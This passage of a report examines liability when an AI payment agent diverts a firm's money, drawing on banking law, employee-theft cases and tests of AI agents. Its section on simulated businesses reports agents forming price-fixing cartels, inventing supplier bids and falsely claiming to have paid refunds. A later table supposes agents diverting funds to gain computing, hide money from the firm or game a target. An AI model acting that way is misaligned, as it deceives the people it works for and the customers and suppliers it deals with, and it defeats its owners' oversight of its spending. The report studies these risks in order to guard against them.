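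If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund it by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. Consumers and the smallest businesses also have rules that support this right, but a larger firm can agree to waive some of them. It can agree that the bank doesn't have to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment, that the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply, and that the deadline for reporting a payment is shorter than the normal 13 months. The parties can't exclude the duty to refund, but it protects the firm less without the other rules, because the firm may then have to prove that the use of its agent's key didn't show the firm's consent.

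A firm should look for these terms before it connects an AI agent to its account. A short reporting deadline is particularly dangerous if the agent reconciles the bank statements. The firm can also ask for terms that give it more protection than the general law does. Leggatt accepted that a bank could promise not to carry out an instruction if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had tricked the customer. Barclays' terms gave it a right to refuse payments that it reasonably connected with fraud, but such a right doesn't protect the customer if the bank chooses to pay.

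### Is the agent a tool of the firm?

In *Growth and regulation*, a speech on 14 July (Bailey, 2026), Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, explained that a principal is normally responsible in law for an agent who stays within their remit, but an agent who goes beyond it becomes personally responsible. An AI agent can't take responsibility because it isn't a legal person. Bailey asked whether it is better seen as a tool, "with the principal fully liable for all that is done and not done". If it is, firms may have to constrain their agents in ways that work against the direction of AI development.

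Bailey told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he thought the principal would be liable, but added that he was not a lawyer and that the point had not been tested much. His account of the existing law is a little too simple for payments. *Philipp* shows that a firm can be bound by an employee who has gone far beyond their remit, as long as the bank had no reason to suspect it. The dishonest employee is also responsible, so the firm can try to recover the money from them. With an AI agent, the firm has nobody to pursue unless a human was involved or the agent's supplier is at fault.

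There are at least three views of an AI agent's legal status, and they lead to different results when the agent diverts money on its own initiative.

The first is that the agent is a tool and its instructions are the firm's own. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on AI and liability. It concluded that AI has no legal personality and can't be liable, and that a business therefore can't be vicariously liable for an AI tool as an employer is for an employee (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* summarises the reasoning). Freshfields reports that the taskforce also concluded that English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI without a special liability regime. However, the statement concerns harm to others and doesn't necessarily settle when an AI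 agent's instruction binds the firm that uses it.

If courts took the tool view strictly, the firm would be worse off with an AI agent than with a dishonest employee. Every instruction from the agent would count as the firm's own, as Mrs Philipp's instructions counted as hers, and the bank would never have to ask about authority, even if it saw signs that authority was lacking.

A second view is that the law should treat the AI agent much like a legal agent for this purpose. The Quincecare duty exists because a bank should make sure an instruction is really the customer's when it has grounds for doubt. Those grounds can exist whether a person or software sent the instruction. Leggatt described the duty as part of a bank's general duty to "interpret, ascertain and act in accordance with its customer's instructions", which doesn't depend on anyone's legal personality. A court would still have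 to replace dishonesty with a test that fits software, perhaps whether the payment served any purpose of the firm's. Banks could fairly object that this would invite a claim whenever an agent made a foolish purchase.

The third view is that some AI systems should eventually become legal persons. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called this option "perhaps radical" in a discussion paper, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It didn't think any current system was clearly advanced enough. Legal personality would help a firm that had lost £40,000 only if the agent had money or insurance to cover the loss.

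The second view seems best of the three for payments. It leaves the ordinary risk with the firm, which chose the agent and set its permissions, but gives the bank a reason to act in the rare case where the evidence is strong.

The government may settle part of this question after the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, which the Treasury published on the day of Bailey's speech. It is considering moving some requirements to the Financial Conduct Authority while keeping those that establish key rights and protections in legislation. The rules on who bears a loss could therefore stay with ministers and Parliament while the authentication rules move to the regulator. The consultation's question about AI agents covers only the payment services rules. A reform could therefore define when an AI agent's instruction counts as consent but leave the courts to decide whether the Quincecare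 duty applies.

### The redirected payment under both systems

The table shows how these rules apply to the redirected payment of £40,000, or $40,000 from the US arm, if the agent used its genuine credentials and the money cannot be recovered.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss in the US | Who probably bears the loss in England |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider deceived the agent, and the bank had no warning | The firm | The firm |
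| The agent redirected the money itself, and the bank had no warning | The firm, unless a court reads "person" literally | The firm |
| The agent redirected the money itself, and the bank had strong evidence of this but didn't ask | Unclear. The bank may fail to prove good faith | The bank, if the Quincecare duty covers AI agents |
| The bank paid without an approval that its agreement with the firm required | The bank | The bank, because the payment was outside its mandate |

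The firm has a reasonably secure claim only in the situation in the last row, and that claim doesn't depend on how the law classifies an AI agent. The firm would need to keep a copy of the restriction and evidence that the bank received it where the agent can't edit them. In the US, the firm may have a separate claim against its own bank if the payee's name and account number didn't match.

The case of the invented supplier would usually have the same result, but with fewer warning signs the firm could point to. Money spent on an unwanted purchase would be harder still to recover, because the bank paid an honest vendor. Lord Terrington's client recovered from the car dealers because they had taken a cheque drawn on a client's account to pay for the solicitor's own car and should have asked about it. A computing vendor that receives an ordinary order from a business has no similar reason to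 ask.

The firm may have a better claim against the company that supplied the agent. Tang argues that US law doesn't clearly resolve disputes between users and suppliers of payment agents, and that the result will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The contract will matter too, and a supplier that charges a few hundred pounds a month is unlikely to have promised to cover a £40,000 loss.

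### What does the bank gain by checking?

The firm bears most of these losses, so its bank has little financial reason to look for them. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 payments of £40,000 to new accounts is a diversion, and that a £5 phone call would catch half of these. Each call would prevent an average loss of £10, so it is worth making. But if the firm bears the whole loss, the bank spends £5 and saves nothing. If the bank bore half the loss, it would break even. The firm could instead pay the bank to make the calls, much as it pays for positive pay.

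US law rewards a bank for having a good security procedure, following it exactly and keeping proof of any better procedure that the customer refused. These practices help against thieves with stolen passwords, but they give the bank little reason to question a $40,000 order that has passed the check. The rule on restrictions makes the bank careful about the limits it has accepted, but it may also make the bank reluctant to accept unusual ones, because a single mistake could cost it the full amount of a payment.

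In England, a bank is fairly safe from liability if it notices nothing, but it may have to act if its system raises an alert. This could discourage banks from monitoring payments closely, as the Studco ruling may do in the US. The effect is probably smaller in England, where anti-money-laundering law and the duty to refund many fraud victims give banks reasons to monitor payments, though mainly for mule accounts.

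Banks could also respond to the risk by using their contracts to restrict or forbid AI agents from using bank credentials, an option Tang points out. A firm that gave its agent an employee's login despite such a term would have broken its contract and would have a weak case for asking the bank to refund its £40,000.

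## What do thefts by trusted staff and tests of AI agents show about what banks catch?

Banks seldom expose thefts by trusted staff. In the two cases below where a bank or card company exposed the theft, it had noticed a company's money going to an individual. An AI agent could misuse a company's money without paying an individual, because honest vendors sell some of the things it might try to buy.

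No public data appear to show how often banks catch AI agents that divert money. The nearest evidence comes from thefts by employees with genuine access to their employers' accounts, and from tests in which AI agents ran small businesses. The employees had valid credentials, as an agent would, so their cases show what banks notice when authentication doesn't help. The tests show how agents behave when they control money, but none appears to have included a bank that could question a payment.

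### How do organisations discover theft by their own staff?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys them every two years. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each respondent described the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey produced 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories, with more from the US and Canada than from any other region.

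Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audits exposed 15% and management reviews 13%, and no other method exposed more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Banks and other financial institutions supplied 3%, so their tips exposed about 1.3% of all the frauds, or roughly 30 cases.

Many of the frauds, such as theft of stock or false expense claims, gave a bank nothing to notice. The two types closest to diversion by a payment agent are billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay bills it doesn't owe, and cheque and payment tampering.

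| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to discovery | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing schemes | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months | $6,400 |
| Cheque and payment tampering | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months | $8,800 |
| All cases | 100% | $104,000 | 12 months | $9,400 |

Even if every tip from a bank concerned one of these two types, banks would have exposed only about 4% of them.

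The figures suggest that once a large theft is under way, somebody other than a bank usually reveals it, but they don't measure the share of thefts that banks catch. A theft that a bank stopped at the first payment would rarely be the largest case an investigator had handled in almost two years, so the survey probably leaves out many of the banks' successes. Some police notifications may also have begun with a report from a bank. On the other hand, the survey also leaves out thefts that nobody discovered, and it accepted only cases in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible.

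The monthly losses help explain why. A typical billing scheme takes $6,400 a month, similar to the £5,000 that the firm with 400 suppliers pays an average supplier. To the bank, the scheme would look like one more supplier, and its payments would stay well within a daily limit of £150,000.

Losses are much smaller when fraud is discovered early. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted six months or less, but more than $1.1m for the 5% that lasted over five years. More than half of the organisations recovered nothing.

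### A thief's own bank raises the alarm

Simon Olver was head of finance, accounting, reporting and tax at a UK bank. According to the City of London Police, he prepared a request to pay £479,044 in corporation tax to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, but replaced HMRC's account details with his own. He had named the account "HMRC Cumbernauld" to make the payment look genuine. His employer authorised the request, and its settlements team released the money. Two weeks later, he did the same with £2,477,122.

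Olver's own bank then told his employer about two very large, suspicious payments into his account. Police arrested him the same day. He had already copied his manager's signature onto a third request, for £1.55m, and investigators think he planned to submit it the next day. He had spent about £238,000 of the money, mostly on luxury goods.

The receiving bank caught this redirected payment because it knew its own customer and could see that an individual's account had suddenly received millions of pounds. The employer's approval failed to stop the payment because a large company does owe corporation tax, so the request looked reasonable.

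But it warned the employer only after the second payment. The first was almost 12 times the £40,000 that the agent diverts in the test cases, and a bank would have much less reason to question that smaller amount. A payee name check might have revealed the fraud before any money left, if the receiving bank had compared HMRC's name with Olver's legal name rather than the label he had chosen.

In a smaller case, no bank seems to have noticed anything. An employee named Burleton set up and scheduled payments to his firm's service providers. He changed the account details on one provider's invoices and diverted three payments to himself, according to the Law Gazette. The firm became suspicious when the provider complained that it hadn't been paid for three months in a row.

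### Two decades in an account with the right name

Rita Crundwell stole $53.7m from Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, while she was its comptroller. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, in December 1990 she opened a secret bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She labelled it "RSCDA", as if it belonged to a sewer fund. She took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8m in 2008.

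On 8 September 2009, for example, Crundwell wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 from two of the city's accounts and deposited them in a third, the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote a $350,000 cheque from that fund to "Treasurer", deposited it in the secret account, and moved $225,000 to her horse business's account. That covered a cheque she had already written for a horse called Pizzazzy Lady. For the auditors, she made a false invoice for a sewer project that the State of Illinois had supposedly completed, one of 159 such invoices she made.

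The banks saw very unusual spending from the secret account. An FBI agent's sworn statement in *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell* (Garry, 2012) traced $3.3m that left the account between September 2011 and March 2012, of which only about $74,000 was related to the city. Since 2007, the account had also paid $2.5m of charges on Crundwell's personal American Express card, including over $339,000 for jewellery. By then, Fifth Third Bank held both the secret account and the Capital Development Fund, so it could have followed the money from the city's fund to her card.

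According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the account began at First Bank South and passed to a series of successor banks, ending with Fifth Third. The most useful control would have been to check for a valid city resolution when the account was opened. A former Fifth Third manager said in a deposition that a city account requires one, but Crundwell had opened hers without it (CPA Practice Advisor (2013)). According to Claims Journal's *Illinois City Targets Bank Over Crundwell Theft* (2013), the manager also acknowledged that the bank had not followed reasonable commercial standards in handling the account. When Dixon sued, the bank argued that Illinois law protected it from liability for Crundwell's dishonesty. The city replied that the protection applied only if the bank had acted in good faith.

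Once the account was open, the other common controls would probably have done little to stop her. Crundwell had authority to move the city's money, so her instructions were properly authenticated. A name check would have returned a match, because the account was in the city's name. Positive pay would have accepted her cheques if she had also supplied the issue file.

The account's monthly statements contained evidence of the theft. The bank sent them to the city's post office box, where Crundwell collected the mail. When she was away, a relative or a colleague collected it and put her letters aside. In October 2011, while Crundwell was on a long leave, the employee standing in for her asked Fifth Third for all of the city's statements. The bank sent them, including one for an account that the mayor had never heard of.

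The request worked because it went straight to the bank and covered every account. A director of a firm that uses an AI agent could likewise ask the firm's bank for a list of all accounts in the firm's name. The list would show any extra account the agent had opened there, even if the agent handled all the firm's post and email. It wouldn't show accounts at banks the firm didn't know it used.

### When the money goes straight to the shops

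Crundwell moved the money into an account first and spent it from there. Sujata Sachdeva, the vice president of finance at the headphone maker Koss, stole about $34m over at least ten years and sent much of it directly to luxury retailers and American Express.

Koss had accounts at Park Bank in Wisconsin. Between December 2004 and December 2009, Sachdeva ordered 359 cashier's cheques there. A bank draws these cheques on its own funds after charging the customer. She used such cheques to steal about $13.3m, according to the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Koss Corporation v. Park Bank* (2017). She disguised some payees with initials, such as "S.F.A., Inc." for Saks Fifth Avenue.

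Park Bank had relevant controls but didn't apply them strictly. Only a few executives had authority over the accounts, yet the bank accepted phone orders from Sachdeva's assistant, who wasn't one of them. It asked no security questions, and employees who collected the cheques didn't have to sign for them. It also sent seven wires totalling $2m to Koss's accounts in Chicago on phone instructions, which its own policy prohibited because Koss had no wire agreement. After the theft came to light, the bank's relationship manager told Koss's chief executive that the number of cashier's cheques had been "strange".

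Stricter checks might not have stopped Sachdeva. She had authority to order the cheques, so if the bank had phoned her to confirm one, she would have confirmed it. A call to the chief executive about the unusual number of cheques would have been much more useful.

American Express exposed Sachdeva. Banks in Chicago had wired it more than $16m of Koss's money since February 2008. On 18 December 2009, an employee in its fraud department phoned Koss's chief executive and told him that company money was paying her credit card bills. American Express knew that the card was hers but the account paying the bills was Koss's.

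Even so, acting on that information took years. The SEC, the US securities regulator, calculated that about $10m of the money Sachdeva took in cashier's cheques also went to American Express. Crundwell's American Express payments came from an account in a city's name, and it was her stand-in at work who exposed her.

Koss sued Park Bank and lost. In 2019, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that under the state's law on dishonest fiduciaries (people entrusted with someone else's money), a bank without actual knowledge of the misconduct is liable only if it acts in bad faith, not if it is merely careless. The court also held that a bank has no obligation to piece together a fiduciary's transactions. A bank therefore has little legal reason to look for a pattern, even though the pattern is the best evidence in a case like this. One cheque to a department store could be for a staff gift, but 359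 cashier's cheques in five years are much harder to explain.

Of these cases, Sachdeva's most resembles an unwanted purchase by an AI agent. The retailers were honest and supplied what she bought, so the banks had no suspicious recipient to investigate. But American Express could still name an individual who benefited from her purchases. If an agent buys computing in the firm's name and pays from the firm's account, the firm is both the buyer and the payer.

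### What have AI agents done with real money?

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let a modified version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees talked Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, although the agent was good at finding suppliers and most of its failures seemed fixable.

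The blue blazer was an error, and the tungsten cubes resulted from outside manipulation. The agent did not divert money for its own purposes in either case. The cubes are still useful for judging bank controls, because the agent lost the money by setting too low a selling price. If it had bought the cubes from a genuine supplier at a normal price, no bank could have found anything wrong with the payment.

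Andon Labs, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, has run similar experiments elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. The company tried six AI models and watched for behaviour such as deception, power-seeking and scamming customers. Sales averaged about $2,000 per machine, far less than the £2m a month that the firm's payment agent handles.

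In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of people. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping pong balls as a gift to itself. Its user had allowed it to buy one such gift for under $5, so this wasn't diversion. But the payment would have looked the same without that permission. The permission was only between the user and the agent, so neither the seller nor a payment company could check it.

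### What have agents done in simulated businesses?

Simulations let researchers give an agent more freedom without risking real money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test made by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The main score is the average over five runs. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents operate machines at the same location.

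| Model | Result | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in five runs | Formed a price-fixing cartel in the competitive version |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Performed worse than some earlier models | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations | Lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote |
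| Claude Opus 5 | Reached a record average of $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Futurism, those for Fable 5 from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and those for Opus 5 from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes that model's improvement and reports that Opus 4.6 and two other earlier models had, among other things, fixed prices and lied about having paid refunds.

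Much of this looks deliberate. The post on Opus 4.8 describes an agent that was well aware it was fixing prices. But the agents cheated customers, suppliers and rivals to make money for the business they ran. None of these results shows an agent diverting money from the business itself.

These results do make diversion somewhat easier to imagine. An agent that will invent a supplier's bid to meet its target might also invent an explanation for a payment, if that helped it reach some other goal. It might equally be honest with its owner even if it is ruthless with everyone else. Tests that score agents on simulated profits can't settle this, because an agent that diverted money would lower its own score.

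The false claims about refunds are the most relevant to banks. If an agent tells a customer that it has paid a refund and records one in the books without sending the money, the bank statement will show no payment. Anyone who compares the books with the statement can catch the false claim. But the bank can't raise an alert, because it has no payment to examine.

The simulated cartels are also a reason not to assume that a second AI agent approving payments will act as an independent check on the first. The agents in the cartels cooperated when it served their goals. However, they were business rivals, not a payer and its checker, and may behave differently in those roles. Among human insiders, ACFE found a median loss of $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together.

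Five runs are also too few to rule out occasional diversion. A firm would worry about an agent that diverted money in one year out of ten, but five simulated years would miss this 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Researchers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A more useful test for this purpose would include a simulated bank. Researchers could give the agent a chance to divert money and count how many diversions the bank's name checks, new-payee limits and monitoring each stopped. The studies of agent payment protocols come closer, but they mostly examine whether a payment matches the user's permission, not whether a bank would question it.

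### What would an agent want the money for?

A dishonest employee usually wants to spend the money. Olver, Burleton and Crundwell moved it to accounts they could spend from, while Sachdeva used it to pay her personal bills. Both methods linked the employer's money to an individual, and a bank or card company had a chance to notice that link.

An AI agent has no rent or credit card bill to pay, but it might divert money for other purposes. The table lists some possibilities, none of which the tests above have shown.

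| The agent's aim | Who receives the money | What a bank might find suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| To follow the instructions of a fraudster who has tricked it | The fraudster, probably through a mule account | The receiving account |
| To keep money where the firm can't reach it | An account that the agent can use | The new account, unless it is in the firm's own name |
| To hire a person for a task of its own | A genuine freelancer | Very little, since firms often pay new freelancers |
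| To get more computing for itself | A genuine vendor | An unusually large bill |
| To support a cause | A genuine charity | A donation from a firm that doesn't usually make them |
| To meet a target, such as paying every bill early | The firm's real suppliers | Almost nothing |

Only the first two aims require an account that the agent or a fraudster can use. For the other four, the recipient is honest, so scoring its account wouldn't help.

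The second aim is probably harder for an agent than for a person, because an employee already has a bank account and an agent has to open or borrow one. Banks normally check identity when someone opens an account, which gives them a chance to stop the diversion before any money moves. Crundwell's account shows that a bank can miss that chance if it doesn't enforce its account-opening requirements. Accounts designed for AI agents could make diversion easier, unless the provider tells a person at the firm about every account it opens in the firm's name.

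The last aim may be the most likely to arise by accident. If a firm judges its agent by the share of bills it pays on time, the agent could improve its score by paying the packaging company's £40,000 invoice while the firm is still disputing the delivery. An employee might do the same, but an investigator would call it poor judgement rather than fraud, so such cases wouldn't appear in ACFE's figures.

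### How far do the human cases carry over?

The four thefts also differ in how easily the same discovery could happen with an AI agent.

| What exposed the employee | Would it expose an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Olver's bank saw company money enter a personal account | Yes, if the agent pays an individual's account. No, if it pays an honest vendor |
| A service provider told Burleton's employer that it was unpaid | Yes, if the complaint reaches a person. It wouldn't happen with an invented supplier or an unwanted purchase |
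| Crundwell's stand-in asked the bank for every statement | Only if the firm arranges for someone to do this |
| American Express saw Koss paying an individual's bills | Probably not, since the agent can buy in the firm's name |

A firm with an AI agent is also likely to receive fewer of the tips that expose human thieves. Employees supplied more than half of the tips in ACFE's survey, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Crundwell earned $80,000 a year and owned a motor home that cost $2.1m. An agent that buys computing doesn't display wealth in this way, and it may have no colleagues who see its daily work.

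An agent also doesn't go on leave. ACFE lists a refusal to take holidays among the warning signs linked to larger losses, with a median loss of $250,000. A firm can get the check that a holiday provides by giving the agent's work to a person for two weeks a year, with statements sent straight from the bank. Crundwell's earlier absences didn't expose her theft when somebody else set her mail aside, so the person taking over needs to see everything the agent normally handles.

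In other respects, an agent is easier to check than an employee. The firm can have a person or separate software examine every payment without offending anyone, and it can suspend the agent at once. It can also give the agent an old invoice again to see whether it makes the same decision, although an agent may not behave the same way twice.

Human thefts are a poor guide to how quickly an AI agent would misspend a firm's money, because they vary widely and an agent could follow either extreme. Crundwell's annual takings grew about 32-fold over 17 years, and a gradual increase gives a bank few sudden changes to detect. Olver took nearly £3m in two weeks, and his bank noticed. A fraudster who tricked an agent would probably want as much as possible before anyone found out, and large payments to a new account would give the banks a fair chance of noticing. An agent that added £5,000 of unneeded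 computing to the firm's bills each month would spend about as much as a typical billing scheme takes. Those schemes last a median of 14 months, even though the employees' colleagues may notice something.
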